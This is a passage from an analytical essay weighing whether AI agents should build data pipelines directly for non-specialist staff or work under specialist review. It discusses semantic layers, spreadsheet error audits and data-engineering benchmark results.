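GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes a similar system called Qubot. Hundreds of employees have run thousands of queries, including some who had never dared to use the data warehouse before. GitHub reports a dramatic fall in questions to its data team, without giving a number. It also claims that Qubot has "zero cost maintenance", but the same post says that product teams, analysts and business teams all supply and maintain the information Qubot uses. GitHub intends Qubot for exploratory questions and says it doesn't replace reports or dashboards.

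OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all sell AI tools, and their success figures come from their own staff. I would expect them to play down the human work involved, so their claim that it is essential is more credible. A chain of four shops probably has nobody to do that work.

### Waiting for better models

Better models might reduce the need for it. Anthropic observes that companies often build a lot of infrastructure to make up for a model's weaknesses, and then the next model makes it unnecessary. It suggests that some firms could wait, if they can tolerate the errors in the meantime. It also regularly removes parts of its own guides that newer models no longer need. OpenAI's agent had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 by the time of ByteByteGo's account.

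How far this argument holds depends on why the agent makes mistakes. Anthropic blames most of its agent's errors on choosing the wrong data, relying on outdated information or failing to find the right information, and considers writing the SQL trivial once those problems are solved. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the agent thousands of files of past queries and confirmed that it read them. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though the files contained the answer to about 80% of the questions it got wrong. A stronger model might make better use of those files and avoid some of these errors.

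Other errors come from facts that nobody has recorded. If the shop manager wants test orders left out but has never told anyone, a better model can't look that up. It might ask her, which would help, but she would still have to understand the question.

### The spreadsheet as the real alternative

A manager who can't wait two weeks for a pipeline will probably download the orders export and add it up in a spreadsheet. Supporters of direct access can fairly say that an agent should be compared with that spreadsheet, since the careful pipeline a specialist might have built doesn't exist.

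Spreadsheets can go badly wrong. The Conversation's *Spreadsheet errors can have disastrous consequences* describes a clerk who entered a customer's bank account number in the refund field, and nobody noticed for seven months. In 2022, the Icelandic bank Íslandsbanki sold shares that were undervalued by up to £16 million after someone combined data from several spreadsheets without cleaning it properly.

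Such stories don't show how common errors are, so researchers have audited spreadsheets that organisations actually use. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has reviewed these audits several times, including in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) and in Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, did an audit of their own. The results vary widely:

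| Source | Spreadsheets | How auditors examined them | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What We Know; What We Think* | 367 | Seven field audits | 24% |
| Panko | 85 | Intensive inspections, taking several days each | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues | 25 | Two researchers each, with errors confirmed by the spreadsheet's developer | 64% |

The newer and more careful audits in the earlier review found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets, so closer inspection explains much of the gap between Panko's two figures. Simple arithmetic also predicts a high rate. If each of a spreadsheet's n different formulas independently has a probability p of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 100 formulas, that is 63%. Panko reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies with 967 people. At that rate, a spreadsheet with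 100 formulas would almost certainly contain an error.

But many errors do no harm. Powell and colleagues raised 381 possible problems with the developers and confirmed 117 as errors. Of those, 47 changed no numbers, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell contained the same value as the right one. Judging by their firm-by-firm account, at most 11 of the 25 spreadsheets had an error that changed a result. A few errors were very serious, and the largest exceeded $100 million. At one small consulting firm, all five spreadsheets were free of errors.

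Powell and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet estimate accurately how common spreadsheet errors are. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives two reasons for caution. Auditors differ on what counts as a significant error, and they may choose spreadsheets that people already suspect, or ones so useful that people have checked them more carefully than usual. The paper also points out that a technically correct spreadsheet can still produce the wrong numbers. The manager's would if she added up the export correctly but left in the test orders, and an agent can make the same mistake.

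So the audits show that the alternative to an agent is often poor, but not that an agent is better. Anthropic's 95% is the share of answers that are right, while Panko's 94% is the share of spreadsheets with an error somewhere, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Many of the audited spreadsheets were also far more complicated than a daily sales total. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same requests to managers with an agent and managers with a spreadsheet, then compare their final numbers.

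An agent's errors could also be worse than those in a manager's own spreadsheet. A manager who builds a spreadsheet sees the individual sales and might notice that Adelaide's appear twice, whereas an agent may show her only the total. Her spreadsheet might also mislead only a few people once, while a pipeline that runs every night could repeat the error each time. But a pipeline leaves code that a specialist can examine later, and Powell and colleagues found that most spreadsheets use undocumented data that nobody can practically check.

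Panko's review also weakens the assumption that code is safe once a specialist has approved it. In several studies, a single inspector found only 20–40% of the errors in software. Xu showed her audience a 160-line query and admitted that she had no idea whether it was wrong. Supporters of direct access can reasonably question how much protection the manager loses by skipping a review like that.

### What has to be true

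OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub offer evidence that staff can get useful answers from data that specialists have prepared. Letting the shop manager order a nightly pipeline with no specialist involved requires more than that:

- The agent has to get the pipeline right more often than she would with a spreadsheet, starting from four words and data that nobody has annotated.
- The pipeline has to stay right when payments arrive late or a till sends the same sale twice, because nobody who can read the code will be watching it.
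- If the figures are wrong, an automatic check or the manager herself has to notice before people act on them.
- Somebody has to keep the definitions and tests up to date. A firm that cuts its data team because the tickets have stopped could see accuracy fall as fast as Anthropic's did.
- Limits on what the agent can touch have to keep mistakes small, and someone has to be responsible for the damage when the only person who approved the plan couldn't judge it.

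## The case for keeping specialists in charge

People who want specialists to stay in charge mostly accept that agents will write the code, but they object to running it before someone who understands it has judged it correct. The two main ways to prevent this are to have specialists review what agents build, or to have specialists write the definitions and components in advance so that agents only combine them.

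In the shop chain, a reviewer would read the revenue query before it went live, notice that it takes the date straight from Square's timestamp, and ask whether that date is right for Adelaide. If the specialist had written the components in advance, "day" would already mean the shop's local day, and the agent couldn't choose another definition.

### Agents build and specialists review

In *AI Data Engineering and the Modern Data Stack*, a discussion from the venture capital firm a16z, one speaker argues that agents work well for people who can read the code and judge whether it is correct. Another says that everyone else has "no way to verify it". The manager's revenue query is only three lines long, so a specialist would need just a few minutes to see that it includes test orders.

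Joseph Machado, a data engineer who has worked at LinkedIn and Netflix, argues that engineers should read an agent's code closely, and he still reads every line himself. In *Why One-Shotting Doesn't Work for Real Data Engineering ft. Joseph Machado* (2026), an interview on the blog of the data warehouse company MotherDuck, he says that one-shotting, or asking for a finished piece of software in a single prompt, fails on real work. If an engineer lets the agent work unchecked, he says, two prompts later there may be 30 files and the engineer has "no idea what's happening".

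He also thinks he can't help people use data unless he knows the data model, meaning how the tables represent the business, and reading the code is one way to learn it. When the manager asks about a low month, a specialist who has read the revenue pipeline already knows how it treats refunds. This is one experienced engineer's opinion, and better models may weaken his claim about one-shotting. But his point about understanding the business would still matter if the agent made very few mistakes.

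Wes McKinney, who created pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, uses a coding agent every day and finds it makes him more productive. In *How Open Source, Python and AI Are Shaping the Data Future* (2026), he compares its output to the work of a motivated but error-prone junior developer.

Agents can also be inconsistent, so approving one good result isn't enough. dbt Labs, which sells software for transforming data and defining business metrics, ran the same agent on the same task three times, and it scored 61%, 100% and 67%. Across the company's trials, agents' mistakes included ignoring existing definitions and writing a test that hard-coded the current answers. Such a test could require Tuesday's revenue to be $1,750, then fail when a late payment correctly changes the total.

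### Snowflake's five stages

Perry (2026), in *More than an AI copilot*, written for the data warehouse company Snowflake, presents five stages on the way to autonomous data engineering. Snowflake describes the engineers' role at each:

| Stage | What the AI does | What engineers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Foundation | Nothing yet | Build and maintain pipelines by hand, and deal with every failure |
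| 2. Copilots | Suggests code as engineers type | Make every decision |
| 3. Human in the loop | Proposes changes, fixes and migrations | Review the code and approve each change before it runs |
| 4. Human on the loop | Carries out selected, well-defined tasks without waiting for approval | Watch, and override the agent when necessary |
| 5. Autonomous | Finds faults, fixes them, checks the results and documents the changes | Set policies, standards and business definitions, and review high-impact changes |

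Suppose Square renames a column overnight. At stage 1, an engineer finds the failed job in the morning and rewrites the query. At stage 2, she does the same with help from autocomplete. At stage 3, the agent proposes a fix and waits for her approval. At stage 4, the agent has already applied the fix, and she can undo it. At stage 5, she may never hear about it unless the firm's rules classify the change as high-impact.

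So the last stage takes specialists out of routine operation. At stage 3, a person reviews each change, but at stage 5, the only check is a set of rules written earlier. It is hard to write a good rule for what counts as high-impact. Filling a missing refunds column with zeros takes one line of code, but it changes every revenue figure from then on. A rule based on results would work better than one based on the size of the edit. For example, the firm could require approval for any change that moves the previous day's revenue by more than 1%. That would catch the zeros if the day had substantial refunds, but not if it had few.

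Snowflake recommends that firms first set up version control and automated tests, then move through the stages gradually, adding human checks where needed. It predicts that operating work will fall almost to zero at stage 5, but it sells the platform and names no customer that has reached that stage. Its example of Travelpass, which it says delivered data over 350% more efficiently, is from stage 1.

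### The time that review takes

Review limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a pipeline takes a specialist 20 hours to build by hand and four hours to review when an agent builds it. She can then deliver at most five times as many pipelines, even if the agent works instantly. She also has to review later changes. If a firm has 200 pipelines that each change once a month, and each review takes half an hour, these reviews take 100 hours a month, more than half of one specialist's working time.

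McKinney calls code review a human bottleneck and says agents tend to write more code than necessary, which gives reviewers more to read. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, a post for the software company Octopus Deploy, argues that reviewers can't keep up and end up approving code they haven't properly considered. Splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 small ones doesn't solve this, because someone can read every piece and still miss that the whole change is wrong. Bristowe says the company's research found that AI saves time in every part of software delivery except code review.

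Requests may also increase. BigDATAwire (2025), a trade publication, reports a concern that agents running whole business functions will need data and send their requests to teams that are already overloaded. A specialist who must approve everything would then delay agents as well as people.

Review therefore makes most sense for pipelines that change rarely and affect important decisions. The shop chain could pay a consultant for half a day to check its revenue pipeline, but it wouldn't do that every time the manager had a question about opening hours.

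### Specialists write the definitions

A semantic layer could let one piece of specialist work cover many requests. Besides defining business terms, it can limit how queries join and filter tables, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey. For the shops, a specialist and the manager could agree on these entries:

```yaml
revenue:
  formula: gross_sales - discounts - returns
  exclude: test orders
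day:
  formula: date in the shop's own time zone
store:
  formula: shop number
```

When the manager types "daily revenue by store", the language model chooses from the entries and returns something like "revenue, by day and store". Ordinary software with fixed rules then builds the query:

```sql
SELECT store_id, local_date,
       SUM(gross_sales - discounts - returns) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE NOT is_test
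GROUP BY store_id, local_date;
```

The model wrote none of this SQL, so it could not leave in test orders or use the wrong time zone. tianpan.co's *Your Data Agent Needs One Definition of Revenue* (2026) describes this as changing revenue from a word the model interprets to a symbol it refers to. The model can still choose the wrong entry. If the layer also defines total sales, and the model picks that when the manager means net sales, the software will build a valid query for the wrong figure.

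Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish this arrangement from a document that explains the same definitions to a model in plain language. A model given such a document still has to write the SQL and apply the definitions correctly. Anthropic's written guides for its own agent are closer to the document.

### Tests of semantic layers against free query writing

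In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, a study for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the two ways of answering questions. They ran each of 11 questions about an insurance company's data 20 times. At first, the layer couldn't express three of the questions because they required connecting too many tables. A language model then wrote three extra data models that joined some of those tables, along with their definitions, and Ganz and Perigaud repeated the test.

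| Questions | Model | Free SQL | Semantic layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight that the layer could express | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% |
| Three that it couldn't | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% | 0% |
| All 11, with the extra data models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |

Ganz and Perigaud stress that when free SQL fails, it tends to produce a plausible wrong number, while a semantic layer produces an error message. But their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87% of the questions correctly when it used the layer, even though the layer could express all of them. Their post doesn't explain those failures, but the model could, for example, have chosen the wrong entry.

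The test also only weakly supports the idea that people must write the definitions, since a language model wrote the ones that closed the gap. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that a competing product got all 220 runs of the same questions right without hand-written definitions. But both companies have a commercial interest in the results, and 11 questions that have been public since 2023 can't show how either product would handle a new firm's data.

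Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, ran a larger independent test on DABStep, a set of questions about payments data. Answering most of the hard questions requires knowing how the business records its fees. For example, an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to everything, but a model given only the tables may treat the value as unknown. Ye gave four models either the tables alone, the tables plus the whole manual, or a set of definitions based on the manual, which they could look up one at a time. The models always wrote their own SQL.

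| Model | Tables only | Whole manual in the prompt | Definitions to look up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

These scores are for the hard questions. Ye worked out most of the correct answers from published leaderboard files. The benchmark's official grading of GLM's runs gave slightly lower scores but the same large gap between the manual and the definitions. Both held the same knowledge, but models applied the fee rules far more often when they could look up the one they needed.

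Ye also turned the definitions into pre-built views, which are stored queries that do the calculation in advance. These correctly answered all 176 questions they covered, or 53% of the hard set, but couldn't answer the rest. A program matched each question to a view and filled in the details, so the perfect score applies only when the right view is chosen.

On those 176 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.9% by looking up definitions and writing its own SQL, while GLM scored 60.8%. So stronger models need pre-built queries less. They still benefit a lot from written definitions, since even GPT-5.6 Sol got only 37% of the hard questions right without any. Ye recommends writing definitions first and building fixed queries only for metrics that an agent keeps getting wrong. These findings support having specialists define the data more strongly than they support banning agents from writing SQL.

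Definitions alone don't guarantee correct answers, though. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, another semantic layer company, gave three models a short document of definitions and let them try each of 100 questions once. Accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5% to about 68%, so almost a third of the answers were still wrong.

A firm can also let the model write SQL and use a gate to enforce the definitions. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that checks each query for the approved formula and required filters, such as one that removes test orders. If a query fails, the model gets a list of the problems and up to three chances to fix it. Across four models, Pillai found no violations of the enforced filters, but even the strongest model sometimes failed to reject an undefined metric or ask for clarification. The system corrects queries with the same checks that Pillai used to score them,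 so the perfect filter result partly follows from the design. The system also used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and firms pay for) as asking for SQL directly.

All these tests use questions about existing tables. A correct definition of revenue won't prevent an error if a connector has loaded Adelaide's sales twice.

### SemPipes and code in a confined space

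*SemPipes* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) limits a language model's freedom in building pipelines that prepare tables for machine learning. The developer writes the pipeline in Python and marks the steps that the model should fill in. Each of these steps must use one of nine operators, such as those for cleaning a column, filling in missing values or creating new columns that might improve a prediction. Each operator has defined inputs and outputs and takes an instruction in plain language.

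*SemPiper* (Ovcharenko, Duarte and Schelter, 2026) gives an example of a pipeline that predicts fraud in online shopping. The developer writes ordinary code to keep only products bought after 2023 and to join them to information about their images. For other steps, the developer gives instructions to operators, and a model writes the code for each one. One operator converts country codes to a standard format, and another creates ten columns about brands and manufacturers. The developer can inspect the code for each operator. In an ordinary chat, the model might respond to a single request by rewriting the filter and the join as well.

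While the prediction model is being trained, SemPipes gives the language model the instruction, information about the data and a summary of the surrounding pipeline. It runs the generated code on a sample and checks, for example, that the resulting table has the expected shape. It can then try variations of the code and keep the version that gives the best predictions. The finished pipeline reuses that code on new data without calling the language model again.

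Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter tested SemPipes' optimised operators on 19 pipelines, some written by experts and some by agents, without changing the pipelines' prediction models. The operators improved results in 18 of them. In three pipelines that predict Scrabble players' ratings, they cut the error by 18–26%, but several other improvements were very small. The generated code needs a secure environment to run in, and SemPipes doesn't yet support time series or video.

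The shops could use the same division of labour. A specialist would write the revenue formula and the join between sales and shops, and an operator would make shop names consistent. But much of SemPipes' success comes from having a score to improve. The developers know which transactions were fraudulent, so they can measure whether new code predicts fraud better. The manager has no such score, and a table with the right shape can still contain the wrong totals.

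### Questions that nobody planned for

Fixed parts only cover questions that someone anticipated. If the manager wants to know whether Adelaide should open at ten, she needs sales by hour, but the layer only defines sales by day. An error message is better than an invented answer, but she still has to ask a specialist to add an entry, and may wait in the same queue that direct access was supposed to remove.

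A better model won't necessarily help. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* confirms that its semantic layer scored zero in both years on the questions it couldn't express, whichever model used it. TextQL, a competitor, uses these results to argue that the problem is the architecture. Adding more pre-built queries helps, but Ye points out that each one covers only the metrics somebody planned for and needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

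Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for important company figures and free SQL for exploration. This is sensible as long as users can tell which one produced their answer. If the layer doesn't cover a question and the agent switches to free SQL without saying so, users may trust an improvised number as much as an approved one.

### Where the two views really part

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both want agents to write most of the code, and both benefit from written definitions, as OpenAI's data agent does. The real disagreements are about six questions:

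1. How bad is a wrong number compared with no number? Suppose an answer is right with probability p, a right answer is worth v, and acting on a wrong one costs c. Using the agent unreviewed is better than having no answer if pv > (1 − p)c, or c/v < p/(1 − p). At 95% accuracy, a wrong answer can cost up to 19 times what a right one is worth, but at 80% only four times. Supporters of direct access tend to think of questions like opening hours, where mistakes are cheap. Their opponents think of tax returns and of pipelines that repeat the same mistake every night.
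2. How often does an agent build the right pipeline without a specialist's help? It has to infer what the manager means and handle the raw data correctly, which the semantic layer tests don't measure.
3. Does the pipeline stay right as new data arrives? Supporters of direct access expect agents to keep it working, while their opponents want someone who understands the pipeline to be watching.
4. Can anything cheaper than a specialist catch the mistakes? If automatic checks or the requester can do it well enough, paying a specialist to read every line is hard to justify.
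5. Does the firm still need people who understand its data? Machado thinks that understanding the data model means understanding the business. In MotherDuck's *Plan Mode All the Time, Substrait over SQL*, from the same series of interviews, Chris Riccomini expects AI to handle most data engineering work soon if it has the right tools. They could both be right if the remaining work is mainly deciding what the data should mean, but a firm would still need to keep enough people who can do it.
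6. Who is responsible for the damage? A specialist who approves a pipeline can reasonably answer for that decision. It is harder to say that of a manager who couldn't read it.

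## Are the pipelines right the first time?

Researchers can measure how often an agent builds a correct pipeline if, unlike the shop manager, they have the correct table to compare with the agent's. A benchmark is a set of tasks whose makers worked out the answers in advance, and several benchmarks now cover data engineering. Each score below is for the models and date given with it. Newer models would probably do better, so the scores are more useful for seeing which parts of the job are hard than for judging what the best agent can do today.

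### ELT-Bench

ELT-Bench, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in April 2025, has 100 pipelines that together draw on 835 source tables and have to produce 203 finished ones. Sixty of the pipelines combine five kinds of source: a relational database, a document database, a web interface, cloud storage and ordinary files. Jin and colleagues spent three to five hours setting up, solving and verifying each pipeline by hand.

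An agent gets separate grades for loading and transformation. It passes loading if every source table arrives in the warehouse with the right number of rows. This is a weak test, because those rows can contain the wrong values. The transformation test is much stricter. A finished table counts as correct only if every required column matches the answer key.

The 2026 scores come from *ELT-Bench-Verified*, the later audit, which ran the test again with a newer model and then corrected the benchmark itself.

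| Date | Agent and model | Loading | Finished tables correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% | 1% (2 of 203) |
| April 2025 | Spider-Agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 57% | 3.9% (8 of 203) |
| March 2026 | SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 22.66% (46 of 203) |
| March 2026, corrected benchmark | SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 32.51% (66 of 203) |

SWE-Agent, the software that lets the model read files and run commands, stayed the same between the first run and the third, so the auditors credit the new model with the improvement. But the 1% in the first run reflects a limited budget as well as bad SQL. Jin and colleagues gave each task $6, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran out of money before it could produce 42 of the 63 tables for which it had loaded the data. The 2026 run cost $343 for all 100 tasks, or an average of $3.43 each.

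### Errors in the answer key

The auditors doubted the 22.66% figure because the best systems for turning single questions into SQL already scored above 81% on a well-known test. Of the 96 tasks that passed loading, nine also passed transformation completely. In six, the agent stopped before it had made all the tables. In the other 81, the agent made all the tables but got at least one column wrong. The auditors investigated all 660 wrong columns.

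For each task, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, the source data, the failed query and the answer key. The agent tried different queries until one reproduced the key exactly, then explained how that query differed from the failed one. This worked for 630 columns. A data engineer read all the explanations and decided whether the original agent or the benchmark was at fault. Three other people did the same for 50 of the columns and agreed on which was at fault 94.7% of the time.

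The benchmark was at fault in 218 columns, or 33.0%:

- In 156 columns, the agent's answer was equivalent to the key, but the grading script rejected it. For example, the agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441 and the key had 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. Every country in that column was marked wrong for this reason.
- In 32 columns, the instructions had more than one reasonable meaning. One asked how many matches each football team won "in the 2010 season". The agent counted the season that ended in 2010, while the key used the one that began then.
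- In 30 columns, no sensible query could produce the key. One column was supposed to identify posts by a website's "most influential user". The key selected two users who ranked about 306th by reputation and ignored those at the top.

Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) contained at least one error of this sort. The agent also made a mistake in 55 of these, so only 12 tasks failed purely because of the benchmark.

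The auditors changed the grading script to accept equivalent answers and removed the 30 columns with an unusable key. They left the ambiguous instructions alone because agents have to cope with ambiguity in real work. The number of correct tables rose from 46 to 66, mostly because of the new script. For a second agent, which used the same model in a different framework, the number rose from 41 to 66, though the two agents did not get exactly the same tables right.

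They removed the 30 columns rather than correcting them because people couldn't agree on the right values either. Three data engineers each wrote queries for all 30 without seeing the answer key. On average, any two of them got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and all three got different results for six columns. A specialist reviewer can see that a definition is missing, but she has to ask someone what it should be because she can't work it out from the data.

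The audit covered only columns that had failed, so it was much more likely to raise the score than lower it. It is somewhat reassuring that reviewers agreed with all 15 of the passing columns they checked. They also checked 15 columns that still failed under the new script and considered seven equivalent to the key, so even 32.51% may be a little too low.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 52.8% of one widely used set of database questions and 62.8% of another. The first set is part of BIRD, which also supplied 78 of ELT-Bench's databases. Jin and colleagues had manually checked every BIRD question they used, but errors remained.

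### The agent's own mistakes

The agent got the remaining 442 columns wrong by itself. The counts in this table come from the auditors, and the examples show what each mistake could look like in the shop chain's pipeline.

| Mistake | Columns | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty logic in the query | 221 | Two shops tie for the highest sales, and the query returns only one of them |
| Wrong type of join between tables | 157 | A shop that sold nothing on a public holiday disappears from the table instead of showing $0 |
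| Wrong table or column | 38 | Revenue comes from the list of payments instead of the list of orders |
| Missing knowledge of the subject | 16 | The agent doesn't know that selling a gift card isn't yet revenue |
| Faulty row identifiers | 6 | The table numbers the shops differently from the sales records, so rows don't match |
| Mishandled empty values | 4 | A missing price counts as $0 and lowers the average |

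Faulty logic and wrong joins account for 378 of the 442, or 86%. All the examples in the table would be silent failures.

Many of the mistakes came from assumptions about what the data looked like. For example, the agent searched for "USA" in a column that used "United States". It also mishandled stray spaces in 12 columns across eight databases, typically by removing spaces that the key preserved. The auditors recommend that agents look at a sample of the values before writing a query and compare the number of rows before and after each join. Both checks take little effort, and a careful specialist would do them anyway.

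The 32.51% score also makes the agent look less reliable than it is for someone who needs only one figure. Under the corrected grading, it got 1,854 of 2,202 columns right, or 84%. That rate may still overstate the manager's chances of getting the right revenue figure, because revenue has to be calculated, while many of the 2,202 columns are simply copied from the source, such as a customer's name.

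### Larger pipelines and messier data

ELT-Bench pipelines are small by the standards of a big company. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, December 2025) tested agents on larger ones. When an agent had to build a pipeline from scratch, the finished code typically ran to more than 2,000 lines in about 40 files. The agents received a detailed specification averaging about 31,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, which is far more guidance than the manager would give.

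GPT-5 did best. Lei and colleagues first graded each part of its pipelines separately, giving it correct inputs whether or not GPT-5 had produced them, and the average score was 62 out of 100. They then gave a part credit only if everything it depended on was also correct, and the score fell to 31. On another 50 tasks, which asked for changes to an existing pipeline, GPT-5 got every part right in only 20%, on a measure that covers eight attempts at each task. (The paper's abstract says "under 20%".)

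The largest share of errors began in the middle of the pipelines, between cleaning the raw data and producing the final reports, where most of the business rules are. Medium-sized edits to existing files were harder than large ones, because large edits often repeat one simple change many times, while medium ones tend to change how the business calculates something. For the shops, an example would be switching from gross to net sales.

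Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark to test how agents handle messy data. They interviewed people at six companies that were building data agents, then damaged public datasets in the ways the companies described. A book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, or a contract's value might be written as "1.5M" in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in the next. Each of the benchmark's 104 questions requires data from at least two databases. The agent doesn't build anything that runs again, but to answer the questions it has to do much of the cleaning and matching that a pipeline would.

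The benchmark dates from March 2026, and the scores come from a later revision that includes GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48%. The grading is slightly generous, since an answer passes if it contains the correct result, even if it also contains incorrect statements.

About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or from a good plan badly carried out. One bad plan averaged the ratings of individual books when the question required an average over all the reviews. The shops could run into the same problem. If Adelaide makes 10 sales averaging $100 and another shop makes 100 sales averaging $10, the average of the two averages is $55, but the average sale is about $18. An example of bad execution was a search for "MALE" in patient records that also matched "FEMALE". (GPT-5 sorted the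 errors into types. A person who checked 30 of its decisions fully agreed with 20, so the percentages are approximate.)

Choosing the wrong data caused only 11% of the wrong answers in the benchmark, but Anthropic lists it among the main causes of its own agent's errors. The two findings are compatible, because 15 of the benchmark's 17 datasets have six tables or fewer, while a large company's warehouse can have thousands. A chain of four shops probably has a number of tables closer to the benchmark's.

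In July 2026, *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 16 models on 100 tasks taken from code that professional engineers had written for real use. GPT-5.5 came first with 74.9 out of 100. The score gives partial credit for partly correct results, and in most tasks 30% of it depends on how the agent worked, for example whether it inspected the data first and checked its output afterwards, so 74.9 is not the percentage of pipelines that GPT-5.5 built correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8 on tasks using MySQL, a very common database, but 69.8 on tasks using Hive, a system for very large datasets.

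Meng and colleagues graded the results by running fixed checks on the finished tables. When they instead had two language models read and grade Claude Opus 4.8's work, its score rose from 74.3 to 82.1 with one and 84.4 with the other. Benchmarks that rely on language models for grading may therefore make agents look better than they are.

In *AgenticDataBench*, released in July, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the skills an agent lacks, which *DataClawEval* and ELT-Bench don't show. They tested agents on 344 data science tasks, 102 of them from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They labelled each task with the skills it needs, from a list of 433, and used a language model to find which ones an agent had applied wrongly. Some of the lowest scores were for advanced work, such as statistical testing in online retail (0.11 out of 1). But in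 Ant Group's business strategy tasks, the lowest score was 0.13, for preparing data and managing columns, which is routine pipeline work.

### Ten steps at 95%

An agent can be good at every step and still often build a faulty pipeline. Meng and colleagues divide a typical task into ten steps:

1. Read the request.
2. Identify the input and output tables.
3. Connect to the database.
4. Inspect the tables and some sample rows.
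5. Work out the rules for transforming the data.
6. Write the code.
7. Run it.
8. Read any errors and revise the code.
9. Check the resulting table.
10. Deliver the finished result.

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get the whole pipeline right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

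If each of ten steps has a 5% error rate and mistakes are independent, about 60% of pipelines will be fully correct. Real mistakes are not independent, so the share could be anywhere from 50%, if no pipeline ever had more than one mistake, to 95%, if any pipeline with one mistake had mistakes at every step.

Mistakes occur together partly because a single misunderstanding can affect several steps. If the agent assumes that Square's times are local, it will choose the wrong rule for dates, write code that follows the rule, and check the table against the same assumption. The ELT-Bench results show some of this clustering. Finished tables have about 12 columns on average. If each column independently had an 84% chance of being right, about 13% of the tables would be fully correct, but about a third were. Tables with fewer columns are easier to get fully right, which explains part of the difference.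 But one wrong join can also spoil many columns in the same table and leave other tables untouched.

Mistakes also pass from one part of a pipeline to the next, which is why GPT-5's score on the *DAComp* test halved when the pipeline's parts had to rely on each other. In the strongest models' work on that test, calculation errors inherited from earlier parts were about three times as common as new ones. Accuracy measured on isolated steps can therefore overstate the accuracy of the whole pipeline.

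Other steps reduce the number of mistakes. Steps 8 and 9 exist to catch problems in step 6, though they mostly catch loud failures.

Trying again helps less than one might expect. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 57% chance of answering correctly on every attempt at every question in the Data Agent Benchmark, it would get over 98% of them right at least once in five attempts. It managed 70%, because it kept failing the same questions. So a manager who asks the agent to build the pipeline five times and compares the results won't discover a mistake it makes every time.

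Some agents are also inconsistent on tasks they can do. Meng and colleagues ran four of the models they tested three times on each task. Hy3, a Tencent model, solved 75.5% of the tasks at least once but only 49.0% all three times. So on about a quarter of the tasks, whether the manager got a working pipeline would depend on the run.

### Why loading is ahead of transformation

Early loading failures looked much more like random slips. In Jin and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-4o loaded the data correctly in 15% of tasks on one attempt and in 57% at least once in five attempts, close to the 56% expected if the attempts were independent. It still produced no correct finished table in any of the five attempts. Better models make fewer slips such as a misplaced bracket in a configuration file, and an error message usually helps to fix them.

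Loading also has a clear goal, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what a row means. The task includes the address of each source, the manual for the copying program and the names of the tables to copy. A status report shows whether each job has finished, and the agent can count the rows in the source and the destination.

A word like "revenue" has several meanings, so somebody has to specify which one a transformation should use. Judging by the auditors' figures, leaving such meanings unstated seems to explain only part of the gap. The auditors attributed 32 of the 660 wrong columns to ambiguous instructions and 16 to missing knowledge of the subject. In their view, agents generally understand what to compute but write the SQL incorrectly. In *DAComp*, GPT-5 also made many mistakes despite having a very long specification. Ma and colleagues found that removing their descriptions of the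 data and hints about its faults lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points.

But it isn't always clear whether an agent misunderstood the request or wrote bad SQL. If two shops tie for the highest sales, a query that returns one of them has faulty logic only if the manager wanted both. Whether to treat a missing value as zero also depends on what the manager wanted. Some of the 221 columns with "faulty logic" probably contain decisions like these.

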